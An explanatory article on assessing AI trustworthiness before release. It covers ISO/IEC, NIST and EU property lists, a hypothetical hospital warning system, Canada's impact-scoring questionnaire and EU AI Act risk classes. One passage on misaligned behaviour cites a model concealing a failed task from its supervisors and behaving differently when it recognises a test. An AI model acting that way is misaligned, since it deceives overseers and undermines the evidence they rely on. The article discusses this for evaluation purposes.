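# Assessing the Trustworthiness of AI Systems Before Release

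## What a trustworthiness assessment before release is

A trustworthiness assessment before release is a check on an AI system before people start to rely on it. Assessors examine the system for qualities such as reliability, safety, fairness and transparency, and a person or board then decides whether it may go into use, and on what terms. Hospitals assess software that advises clinicians, regulators assess driverless cars, and AI companies assess their own models. They use different names for the assessment (evaluation, audit, review, conformity assessment) and different lists of qualities, but they follow similar steps.

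### Trustworthiness and trust

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way" in *Trustworthiness* (ISO/IEC TS 5723, 2022), a short vocabulary. A group within their joint committee on information technology, ISO/IEC JTC 1, reached this wording by collecting contributions and distilling what they had in common.

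The definition is relative because it refers to "expectations". According to a note in the vocabulary, the characteristics that matter depend on the sector and the product, and the fifteen it gives as examples do not include fairness. The definition does not specify whose expectations count when, for example, patients and hospital managers expect different things. It is also strict, because "verifiable" requires measurement and objective evidence. A system that works well does not meet the definition if its owner cannot show that it works well. Researchers have not settled the concept of trustworthiness. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two conferences on AI ethics and fairness, describes it as "a contested terrain" where technical, psychological, ethical and societal ideas sometimes conflict.

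Trust, by contrast, belongs to the person who relies on the system. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) follows the researchers Lee and See in defining it as a user's willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of an automated system under uncertainty. People can trust an untrustworthy system or fail to trust a trustworthy one. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) links excessive trust to misuse of a system and insufficient trust to disuse. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) counts trust as warranted only if a change in the system's trustworthiness would change the trust. Trust based on a polished interface fails this condition, even though good interfaces and good models often go together because well-funded developers can afford both. A user who trusts the model because of its interface would keep trusting it if the model got worse.

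Experiments with clinicians suggest that this is a practical worry. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses, 21 fictional cases with AI recommendations, 11 of which were deliberately wrong. The participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected about one in six of the correct ones. They accepted this much wrong advice even though they rated it as less trustworthy than the correct advice, by roughly three quarters of a point on a seven-point scale. It was a pilot study with an online panel, and few hospitals would buy a tool that is wrong half the time. But a study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a similar problem. When a supposed AI product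 suggested the wrong category for a mammogram, the share that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the share for very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. An assessor therefore cannot take the confidence of staff as evidence that a system is sound, or assume that staff will catch its mistakes.

### From intended use to decision

An assessment links a proposed use to a decision through a chain of six steps, each of which supplies the material for the next.

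| Link | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | A proposal to use the system | A written account of the task, the users, the people affected and the setting |
| Property | The intended use, and what people expect or fear from it | The qualities on which to judge the system |
| Criterion | One property | A statement specific enough for an assessor to find it met or unmet |
| Evidence | The criteria and the system | Test results, analyses, documents and observations |
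| Judgement | The evidence, set against each criterion | Findings, and an account of the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards |
| Decision | The findings, the residual risk and the expected benefit | Release, release under conditions, or refusal |

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft guide to assessment schemes, describes nearly the same sequence for products of every kind. Assessors start with an object and a set of "specified requirements", gather information about the object, review it, and decide whether it shows that the object meets the requirements. (Product law uses "conformity assessment" more narrowly, for the procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements before it reaches the market.) The guide's "decision" corresponds to the judgement in the table. Whether to release the system is a further question. For example, a hospital with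 too few nurses to answer the alarms may turn down software that met every criterion.

Much of the difficulty lies in turning a property into a criterion. A requirement can be as general as "safe to use", but ISO/IEC advise scheme owners to write requirements as results, with limiting values and tolerances where these apply. Loose rules let a scheme cover many products but may lead two assessors to different results, while very detailed rules bring consistency but can make the scheme narrow or slow to change. *Information technology* (2024), ISO/IEC's working draft of guidance on assessing AI systems, warns that a property would probably have to be dropped if nobody could state it as a requirement, because no one could then assess it. An assessment can therefore leave out a quality that matters to patients even though no one judged it unimportant.

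The order of the links also matters. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) explains that the requirements come first in an audit so that the auditor knows what information to collect. Also, a team that sees the test results before choosing a criterion can, without quite meaning to, choose one that the system happens to meet.

A hypothetical hospital is considering software that reads patients' vital signs and laboratory results and warns staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate. To assess the software, the project team first writes down its intended use, which is to prompt a nurse on a general ward to check a patient, with the nurse and the doctor on call making every treatment decision. The people affected include the patient who triggers the warning and the patients the nurse leaves to answer it.

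The team derives several properties from this use, including reliability. "Reliable" is too vague to check, so the team writes specific criteria. The software must flag at least a stated share of the patients who later deteriorate, early enough for a doctor to reach them, and must stay under a stated number of false alarms per shift. The team gathers evidence by running the software on past records. It then runs a silent evaluation, using live data but hiding the warnings from ward staff. Suppose the software meets the criteria on every ward except one, where nurses record vital signs less often. The team judges the detection criterion unmet there and describes the residual risk, including the chance that staff will take the absence of a warning as reassurance. The hospital's review board, which decides on release, approves the software for the other wards and withholds it from that one until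 recording improves.

### Who assesses

ISO/IEC classify assessors by their relation to the thing being assessed. A first party provides it, like the developer of the warning software. A second party has a user's interest in it, like the hospital that buys the software. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest, like an outside testing laboratory. A consultant who works on the developer's behalf and under its control is still a first party, even if the report carries the consultant's name. ISO/IEC list regulators who protect consumers as an example of second parties because they represent users' interests, although most people would call them outsiders.

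Assessors differ in what they can see, what they stand to gain and what they can enforce. The developer has the code, the training data and the longest experience of the system's failures, but also the strongest interest in a favourable result. The hospital knows its own patients and working habits but may see only what the developer chooses to disclose. An outside laboratory has less at stake but also depends on access. A regulator may be able to compel disclosure and forbid a sale, depending on the law. If the hospital builds the software itself, it is both developer and user, so there is no sceptical buyer to check the system. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, an internal team can still be impartial (objective about the outcome) but not independent (free from the other party's control).

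### The model and the system around it

The model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs, and the system is the model plus everything that makes it usable. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) applies its method mainly to the deployable system, "including its prompts, tools, interfaces, and guardrails". In the hospital, the model produces a risk score. The system also includes the feed of laboratory results, the threshold at which a score triggers an alarm, and the screen on which the alarm appears. The nurse who has to notice the alarm is part of the system's setting. Even a model that ranks patients very well will not help them if the laboratory results arrive hours late or the nurse cannot see the screen.

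Test results for a model are therefore one piece of evidence about a system, and how much they matter depends on how the system will be used. Raza and colleagues give the example of a personal-care agent. Assessors may need to test whether it hands control to a human when a user is in distress. For an educational agent, they may instead need to test whether it keeps to the evidence when a student would prefer that it agree. The same model could be used in both products. A general-purpose AI model has no fixed uses at release, so assessors may have no single setting to examine.

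Standards bodies have not yet agreed on how to draw the boundary around the object under assessment. According to a proposal on the website of BSI, the British standards body, ISO/IEC 42007, the guidance on assessment schemes for AI systems, does not define how to describe that object. The proposal suggests a common framework for doing so. The guidance is still a draft (*Information technology*, 2026), and its public enquiry ran until 3 November 2026.

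### Principles, certificates and monitoring

Organisations often publish principles for their use of AI, such as a promise that their systems will be fair. Such a promise includes no criterion that a system could fail and no evidence about any particular system.

A management-system certificate covers how an organisation manages its AI work rather than the AI product itself. ISO/IEC 42001 sets the requirements, and an independent body audits the organisation's management system against them under the rules for certifiers from ISO/IEC (2025). Some contributors to the 2024 ISO/IEC draft wanted to combine this certificate with certification of the AI product, as the strongest basis for trust. Others objected that an organisation with a management system sets its own objectives and makes its own risk assessment, which may fall short of what stakeholders would accept. The JRC, the European Commission's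 research service, observes that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the EU's AI Act concerns risks to individuals. The European Commission's *General FAQ* accordingly describes the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 as not aligned with the quality management system that the Act requires. A supplier's certificate gives the hospital some reason to expect orderly records and clear responsibilities, but it does not show whether the software will catch deteriorating patients on the hospital's own wards.

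Monitoring after release repeats parts of the assessment while the system is in use. ISO/IEC call this surveillance and say it is needed for objects that can change significantly over time. That description fits AI software, since a supplier may update the model and a hospital may change how its nurses record vital signs. Their guide also recommends that schemes specify how much a product may change before it needs a new assessment. Monitoring can reveal failures that earlier tests did not detect, but only after some patients have been exposed to them, so it cannot replace assessment before release.

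### Where the practice comes from

The model of judging a product against published criteria came from computer security. The US Department of Defense issued its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, in 1983, and several governments later merged their schemes into the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security. The drafters of the 2024 ISO/IEC guidance still looked to the Common Criteria when they debated whether to call their activity evaluation or assessment. Safety engineering for aircraft, cars and industrial plant contributed the assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) trace work on trustworthy autonomous systems to this tradition in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*. They also argue that classical safety engineering fits generative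 models poorly, because it presupposes a yes or a no, while a generative model draws its outputs from a probability distribution.

The vocabulary of fairness, transparency and accountability comes more from the AI ethics principles of the late 2010s. By 2019, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena had counted 84 documents setting out such principles, according to *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025). An expert group set up by the European Commission published its own guidelines that year, and in 2020 turned their seven requirements into checklists, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI. The checklists addressed a common complaint about ethics guidelines. Franzke reviewed 70 sets and found that they largely ignored how to apply principles to the use of technology. Papademas and colleagues warn that principles without practical methods can serve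 as "ethicswashing", a show of commitment without substantive action. They also find checklists inadequate, because organisations that assess themselves rely on their own subjective judgement.

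## The properties that systems are judged on

Assessors can usually take the properties for a review from lists published by public bodies and research institutes. Most of the properties an assessor will meet appear in four lists, which come from the US standards agency, an expert group of the European Commission, a German research institute, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. The lists overlap a good deal but group the properties differently, so two assessors can test the same behaviour and report the result under different headings.

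### The four lists

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework's chapter on properties, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: safe; secure and resilient; valid and reliable; explainable and interpretable; accountable and transparent; privacy-enhanced; and fair, which includes controlling harmful bias.

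NIST is revising version 1.0, which is still the current edition. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House told the agency in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The instruction does not mention fairness, so the characteristic about harmful bias may survive, perhaps reworded. NIST's main page on the subject, *AI Risk Management Framework*, lists two additions since 2023: a profile for generative AI and, in April 2026, a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. The agency now files its AI work under a new heading, but NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last changed in September 2026, still uses the framework's old name.

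The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page summarizes the seven requirements that its High-Level Expert Group on AI presented in April 2019: transparency; accountability; technical robustness and safety; human agency and oversight; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; privacy and data governance; and societal and environmental well-being. The list is broader than NIST's because it also covers future generations and other living beings.

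In *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), the High-Level Expert Group on AI turned the seven requirements into questions for self-assessment. Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation methods and frameworks*, count 135 yes-or-no questions. One is whether the system has a "stop button" or some other way to abort an operation safely. Another is whether the organisation has procedures to keep users from relying on the system too much. An honest yes shows that these procedures exist, but not that they work. The group does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the requirements, and it lets organisations pick the questions that suit their system.

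The German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS published its *AI Assessment Catalog* in German in 2021 and in English in 2023. The catalogue has six dimensions: reliability, safety and security, fairness, data protection, transparency, and autonomy and control. The institute found the general guidelines, including those of the EU group, too abstract for companies to apply, and intends the catalogue to help them work out criteria for a particular application.

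ISO and IEC start from their general model of software quality, which has eight characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, usability, reliability, security, maintainability and portability. ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) extends that model to AI by adding narrower qualities under these headings, such as robustness under reliability and transparency under usability. It also separates the quality of the product from its "quality in use", which concerns what happens when particular people use it in a particular setting. Voting on a draft second edition closed on 12 March 2026, and ISO lists the edition as under development. The version that CEN, the European standards committee, circulated as *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* adds environmental sustainability and a separate model for the quality of AI services.

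### What the properties mean

NIST borrowed many of its definitions from ISO/IEC, so the two lists define the technical properties more similarly than their headings suggest. A system is valid if objective evidence confirms that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use. It is reliable if it performs as required, without failing, for a stated period under stated conditions. Accuracy is the closeness of its results to the true values, or to values accepted as true. Robustness is the ability to maintain performance when circumstances vary. The hospital's warning software might be accurate on last year's records but not robust if its accuracy drops sharply during a flu epidemic.

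A safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. A secure system keeps its data and functions confidential, intact and available by preventing unauthorised access and use. A resilient system can withstand an unexpected event or recover from it, and can degrade gracefully when full service is impossible.

Privacy covers people's freedom from intrusion and their control over what others learn about them. Data protection is narrower and means handling personal data as the law requires. Fairness is the absence of unjustified differences between groups in how well a system works or how much harm it does. NIST warns that ideas of fairness differ between cultures and applications, and that a system whose predictions are balanced across groups may still be unfair, for example if it is inaccessible to people with disabilities.

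Transparency, in its broadest sense, is the availability of information about a system to the people who need it. Explainability concerns how a system produced an output, and interpretability concerns what the output means for the system's purpose. Human oversight is the ability of people to understand a system, intervene in it and halt it. ISO/IEC divide this ability by role. "User controllability" is the user's ability to control the system, as when a nurse silences a false alarm, and "intervenability" is the operator's ability to step in to prevent harm, as when a hospital's technicians take the software offline. Accountability means that identifiable people answer for the system and its results, and that people it harms can obtain redress. Societal and environmental well-being covers effects on work, democracy, the natural world and people who never use the system.

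| Property | NIST | High-Level Expert Group on AI | Fraunhofer IAIS | ISO/IEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and reliability | Valid and reliable | Technical robustness and safety | Reliability | Functional correctness; reliability |
| Robustness | Within valid and reliable | Technical robustness and safety | Within reliability | Robustness |
| Safety | Safe | Technical robustness and safety | Safety and security | Freedom from risk |
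| Security | Secure and resilient | Technical robustness and safety | Safety and security | Security |
| Privacy | Privacy-enhanced | Privacy and data governance | Data protection | Within societal and ethical risk mitigation |
| Fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness | Within societal and ethical risk mitigation |
| Transparency | Accountable and transparent | Transparency | Transparency | Transparency |
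| Explainability | Explainable and interpretable | Within transparency | Within transparency | Within societal and ethical risk mitigation |
| Human oversight | Within safe | Human agency and oversight | Autonomy and control | User controllability; intervenability |
| Accountability | Accountable and transparent | Accountability | No separate item | Within societal and ethical risk mitigation |
| Effects on society and the environment | No separate item | Societal and environmental well-being | No separate item | Societal and ethical risk mitigation |

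The same test can belong in several rows. Suppose an assessor feeds the hospital's software falsified readings designed to keep its risk score low. NIST would count the result under security, and ISO/IEC under robustness. Scher and colleagues, who merged seven frameworks into one list, put resistance to such attacks under reliability, while Raza and colleagues score it under safety. A reader who compares two reports by their headings could conclude that one system is insecure and another unreliable when both have the same weakness.

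Small differences in wording matter too. The vocabulary that NIST quotes defines robustness as maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances". The 2023 quality model requires it "under any circumstances", a standard that no real system can meet. An assessor who uses that model has to specify the circumstances before applying the criterion.

### Transparency as an example of one word with several meanings

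NIST defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it. ISO/IEC defines it as the degree to which appropriate information reaches the relevant stakeholders. A manual that sits unread on a hospital's intranet arguably meets NIST's definition but not ISO/IEC's. The EU group's requirement is broader than both, since it covers traceability, explanations of decisions and the business model behind the system.

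NIST also distinguishes between transparency, explainability and interpretability. When patient-monitoring software raises an alarm, transparency can let users see what happened, such as that the alarm went off at ten past three. Explainability can let them see how the software reached its decision, such as by combining six readings into a score that crossed a threshold. Interpretability can let them understand why in terms they can act on, such as that the patient's blood pressure is falling while the heart rate rises, so someone should go and look.

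In *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues compared how seven documents treat transparency, including the EU guidelines, the EU's AI Act, an ISO/IEC vocabulary and the Fraunhofer catalogue. At least two researchers read each document and marked each of 24 criteria as present, absent or unclear, and a larger group settled disagreements. No two documents' concepts of transparency were fully compatible, and three documents, including the Fraunhofer catalogue, gave no clear definition. All but one called for explanations of particular outputs. The documents differed most over who transparency is for. All considered end users, but only four explicitly mentioned testing and auditing organisations, and only two gave specific attention to regulators.

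The study's diagnosis is persuasive, although the study was a pilot, its ratings needed interpretation, and the documents date from 2019 to 2024, when the technology changed a great deal. Most of the documents define transparency indirectly, through the measures they recommend, without first deciding what it is for. Calling a system "transparent" therefore tells readers little unless the criterion specifies which information must reach whom. For example, the supplier of the ward software could meet a criterion that every nurse on shift can see which readings raised the score but fail one that an outside auditor can inspect the training data, or the reverse.

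### Properties of the system, the organisation and the outcome

Reliability is a property of the system, and a laboratory can test it with the software and suitable data. Accountability depends mostly on the organisation. Testing the software can't show who will be responsible if it misses a patient, so the assessor has to read contracts, job descriptions and complaints procedures. Social benefit depends on what people do with the system, so an assessor can only forecast it before release.

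The published lists tend to mix these up. ALTAI has questions about cyber-attacks, risk management and the effect on democracy in a single series. ISO/IEC come closest to sorting them. They separate product quality from quality in use, and the draft second edition describes trustworthiness both as an organisational process and as a set of system properties. But the 2023 model also has an item called "societal and ethical risk mitigation", whose explanatory note covers accountability, fairness, privacy, labour practices and respect for the rule of law. A single rating for all of that would be hard to interpret. The OCC (2026), the US regulator of national banks, has a framework for bank examiners with sixteen components, many of which, such as internal audit and vendor risk, describe the bank more than its software.

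The same word can also describe either the software or the organisation responsible for it. Raza and colleagues use a technical definition of accountability for systems, which requires that an entity's actions be traceable to that entity alone. A good log meets this requirement. The hospital's log might show exactly when the software raised an alarm and which nurse dismissed it, even if nobody has settled whether the hospital or the supplier would compensate the patient. An assessor who accepts the log as proof of accountability has checked only the software.

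### How properties depend on one another and conflict

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics, because good security and full documentation do not make up for poor performance. Accountability depends on transparency, since people cannot properly answer for a decision that no one can reconstruct. Transparency does not make a system accurate or fair, but without it an assessor will struggle to establish whether the system is either. These links affect the order of work. If the feed of laboratory results is unreliable, the hospital team should repair it before testing for fairness, because the repair may change the system's results for every group.

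Other properties conflict with each other. NIST mentions tension between accuracy and interpretability, interpretability and privacy, and accuracy and robustness. ISO/IEC add functional adaptability, the ability to learn from new data and from the results of earlier actions. More adaptability generally helps, but a system that learns from its own past decisions can also reinforce its mistakes.

A hospital could easily face a conflict between privacy and fairness. Suppose the test records contain 200 patients who deteriorated, 20 of them from a small ethnic minority. The software flagged 10 of those 20 (50%) and 153 of the other 180 (85%). Twenty people on a few wards are easy to identify, so the hospital's privacy officer asks the team to merge the groups before reporting. The merged figure is 163 out of 200, or 81.5%. If the criterion requires 80%, the software passes, and the board never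 learns that the software missed half of the minority patients who deteriorated.

Adding random noise to the counts, another common way to protect privacy, does not solve the problem. An error of up to five patients in either direction would put the larger group's rate between about 82% and 88%, but the smaller group's anywhere from 25% to 75%. NIST warns that privacy techniques can reduce accuracy in this way when data are sparse, and so affect decisions about fairness.

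The hospital might let two analysts study the unmerged records under a duty of confidentiality and give the board only the rates. That preserves the fairness check, but two more people see sensitive records, and the rates may still reveal something about a very small group. According to NIST, analysis can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but the choice depends on the values at stake, and the organisation should make it openly and be able to justify it. Here the case for looking at the groups separately is strong, because deterioration could otherwise go unnoticed and the loss of privacy can be kept small.

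### What the older lists leave out

The ward software could be accurate, safe and fair but still useless if, for example, it flags only patients the nurses are already watching. The NIST, EU and Fraunhofer lists have no heading for usefulness. The ISO/IEC model covers it better because ordinary software engineering had long included usability and effectiveness. NIST's *Manage*, part of the guidance that accompanies the framework, addresses usefulness later, when a decision is made, by advising organisations to weigh risks against benefits and to ask whether AI is the right solution at all.

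Hospital frameworks include usefulness among the properties they assess. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, from a US coalition of health and technology organisations, covers software that supports clinical decisions, and the first of its four headings is "usefulness, usability, and efficacy". FUTURE-AI, a framework for medical imaging that Scher and colleagues describe, has usability among its six principles. However, usefulness is hard to judge before release. CHAI schedules one of its measures, the time staff take to complete a task with the software, for after the hospital has introduced it. A board that decides earlier has to rely on a small trial or a forecast.

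Developers of general-purpose models add two concerns: dangerous capabilities and misaligned behaviour. A dangerous capability is an ability, such as breaking into computer networks, that could cause serious harm through a malicious user or through the model's own actions. Misaligned behaviour is conduct that departs from what the developers intended, such as concealing a failed task from the people supervising the model. The older lists mostly concern ways in which a system falls short of its function, though they also give misuse some attention, and ALTAI has a question about malicious use. A dangerous capability is something the model does well, so making the model more accurate and reliable may increase the danger.

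Raza and colleagues include dangerous-capability risks under safety and treat capability as a separate dimension. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability that a system gives its users ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term some US agencies now use). Misaligned behaviour is harder to place in the lists, and Raza and colleagues have no separate heading for it, although they count harmful actions under safety. Misaligned behaviour also weakens the evidence for every other property, because good results on safety or fairness mean less if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

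### Long lists and short lists

A long list of properties is useful mainly as a reminder. ISO/IEC offer their characteristics as a way for teams to check that their requirements are complete. Raza and colleagues keep the same eight dimensions for every system and have assessors mark those that do not apply, so that gaps in the report are visible. In its *Measure* guidance, NIST asks organisations to document the characteristics that they will not or cannot measure. That would help prevent a property from being left out of an assessment merely because nobody could state it as a requirement. If trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", as NIST puts it, a team that never considers a property may overlook the one that matters most.

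One argument for a short list is that assessors have limited time and money. NIST accepts that its characteristics rarely all apply in every setting. Scher and colleagues found that the frameworks they studied all mention many dimensions, but that not all give an auditor enough detail to assess each one. One of them, from the testing company TÜV Austria, has about two hundred requirements. Long lists can also lead assessors to count one problem several times. If nurses on one ward record vital signs too rarely, the software may look inaccurate, fragile and unfair to that ward's patients, and be marked down for all three. CHAI's four headings leave more room for specific measures under each, but privacy is not one of the four.

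A long list of properties is most useful at the start of a review, when an omission does the most harm, and least useful during testing, when each extra property takes time from the others. The hospital team could go through the EU group's seven requirements in an afternoon, add usefulness, and remove whatever isn't relevant to a ward alarm. It might drop environmental well-being because the software runs on servers the hospital already has, and record that reason so the review board can challenge it. The team can then spend its testing budget on missed patients, false alarms, differences between groups, and whether a nurse can tell why the alarm went off.

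## How the risk of a use decides which review the law requires

The hospital team can decide which properties matter most for a ward alarm, but it cannot always decide how much checking is enough. Where a law or government policy applies, the minimum usually depends on the risk class of the intended use. Someone describes the use, a rule assigns it a class based on that description, and the class determines what evidence the developer must produce, who reviews it and who may refuse approval. Software that predicts which patients will miss an appointment might need almost no review if a clinic uses it to send reminders, but much more if the clinic uses it to give those patients' slots to others.

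Governments sort AI uses by risk in different ways. Canada's federal government scores each use by adding up points, while the EU checks the use against lists written into law. US federal agencies look at how much a decision depends on the software's output. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers how much harm a medical device could do and whether a similar one is already on the market.

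### Canada: a score out of 169

Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire before they automate an administrative decision, which is an official decision that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. The rules cover software that supports a decision as well as software that makes one, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

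Answers to the risk questions can add up to 169 points. Questions about data are worth the most (55), followed by the impact on people and the environment (52), the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and a single question about the kind of decision (8). Safeguards have a separate score of up to 77 points. Only a department that earns at least 80% of the safeguard points deducts 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level.

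Anyone may reuse the questionnaire, so suppose the hospital team uses it and the ward software scores 92 risk points. That is 54% of 169, which puts the software in Level III. If the team earns at least 62 safeguard points, it passes the 80% mark and can deduct 15% from the risk score. This leaves 78.2 points, or 46%, and moves the software down to Level II. With only 61 safeguard points, the team gets no deduction and the software stays in Level III.

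In a federal department, that one point would change who has to be involved:

| Level | Score | Outside experts | Final decision on each case | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little to no impact | 0–25% | None | Software may decide alone | None |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one | Software may decide alone | None |
| III: high | 51–75% | At least one | A human | Deputy head of the department |
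| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two | A human | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

These requirements come from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive also lets a department publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. Required staff training also increases with the level, from none at Level I to recurring courses with proof of completion at Level IV. The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing, transparency and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

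The scoring has some odd consequences. A system that earned all 60 points available for its impact and for the kind of decision, but none elsewhere, would score only 36%, which is Level II. Few real systems would score this way, but the level still depends heavily on matters other than the harm a wrong decision could do. The deduction for good safeguards can also change who has the power to refuse a system. A raw score of 150 is 89%, well into Level IV, but the deduction lowers it to 75%, and the department's own deputy head then decides instead of the ministers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also tells departments that don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score, so a team that hasn't investigated a risk can score lower than one that has.

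Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, when they must publish the result. They have to review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Only a new assessment can lower a system's level, even after the department adds the safeguards that the level requires.

A refusal at Level III or IV binds the department as a matter of government policy. A department that ignores the directive can face any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows and the Treasury Board thinks appropriate. At Levels I and II, the 2023 text doesn't name anyone who must approve the system, so nobody has a specific duty to refuse it. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, completed on an older version of the questionnaire, assigns 30 risk points and Level I to a tool that helps manage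 a claims workload. The tool therefore needed no peer review or public notice.

Such publications reveal little about refusals, because when officials stop a project at the design stage, they may never publish anything about it. The centre of government may have been unsure whether departments were complying. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed that a senior official in each department sign and submit a summary of how a system meets the directive before it goes live. The stated goal was to "increase and verify" compliance.

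### The EU: lists of products and uses

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, but its rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can become high-risk. First, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. Second, a system can be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes recruitment, exam grading, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients.

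The ward software would probably be high-risk through product law. EU law treats software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment as a medical device, and most such software needs an outside assessment.

Both routes to high-risk status have exceptions. A system on the list of uses is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task such as sorting incoming documents. Systems that profile people cannot use this exemption. For products, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to exclude AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or user assistance, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The same amendment removed machinery from the Act's main high-risk regime and required the Commission to write equivalent rules into machinery law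 by August 2028.

The company that puts a high-risk system on the market, which the Act calls the provider, must prepare a technical file. The file must describe the system's intended purpose, design, training and test data, human oversight measures and risk management. It must also report test results with the measures of accuracy used, known limitations, accuracy for particular groups of people, and the plan for monitoring the system after release. For the ward software, an assessor should be able to find in the file how many deteriorating patients the software missed, in which hospitals, and whether it missed more in some groups than in others. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form.

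Who checks the file depends on the kind of system.

| System | Who assesses it | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, such as remote face recognition | The provider or an outside body, at the provider's choice, if it has fully applied the official standards; otherwise an outside body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law specifies, often an outside body | 2 August 2028 |

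The outside bodies are "notified bodies", organisations that a national authority has designated to assess products. Under the 2024 wording of the Act, which SpringLex reproduces, they have no role in the listed uses other than biometrics, so a company that sells software for screening job applicants assesses its own product. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the procedure, sets out the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical file against the requirements, and verifies that its design and development process matches the file.

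According to the European Commission's *Article 43* summary, the choice of review for biometric systems depends on harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU has officially recognised. If a provider follows one, the law presumes that it meets the corresponding requirement. For regulated products, a manufacturer whose product law permits self-assessment can use that option for a high-risk system only if it has applied recognised standards or official specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for such systems.

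As of October 2026, all but one of these standards were still in development. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated that month, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The delay was one reason lawmakers moved the high-risk dates from August 2026 and August 2027 to those in the table. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard, which covers quality management, in July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, it gained official recognition on 14 October. A provider can therefore get a presumption of compliance for how it organises its work, but not yet for the accuracy or robustness of its software.

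Under the amendment, a provider that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. A supplier that launched the ward software in July 2028 could keep selling that version for years under medical device law alone. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption spares hospitals from losing tools they already use, but it also gives suppliers a reason to launch early and then avoid improvements that might count as significant changes.

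Once the high-risk rules apply, a provider that needs a certificate from a notified body will not be able to sell its system lawfully without one. A provider that assesses its own system will not need outside approval beforehand, but national authorities will be able to investigate afterwards, impose fines and take the system off the market. No refusals have been recorded under these rules because no provider has had to comply with them yet.

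### US federal agencies: how much the decision depends on the output

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. Under the memorandum, a use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety, even if a human oversees the decision. The memorandum also lists uses that are presumed to be high-impact, including several in health care. An agency that disagrees about a particular system must document why.

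If a Department of Veterans Affairs hospital planned to use the ward software, the department would have to test it before deployment in a way that reflects the results expected in real use, and prepare a plan for reducing the risks. A supplier's refusal to share code or training data would not excuse the department from testing. The department could still run sample records through the software and check the outputs, or send the supplier test data and obtain the results.

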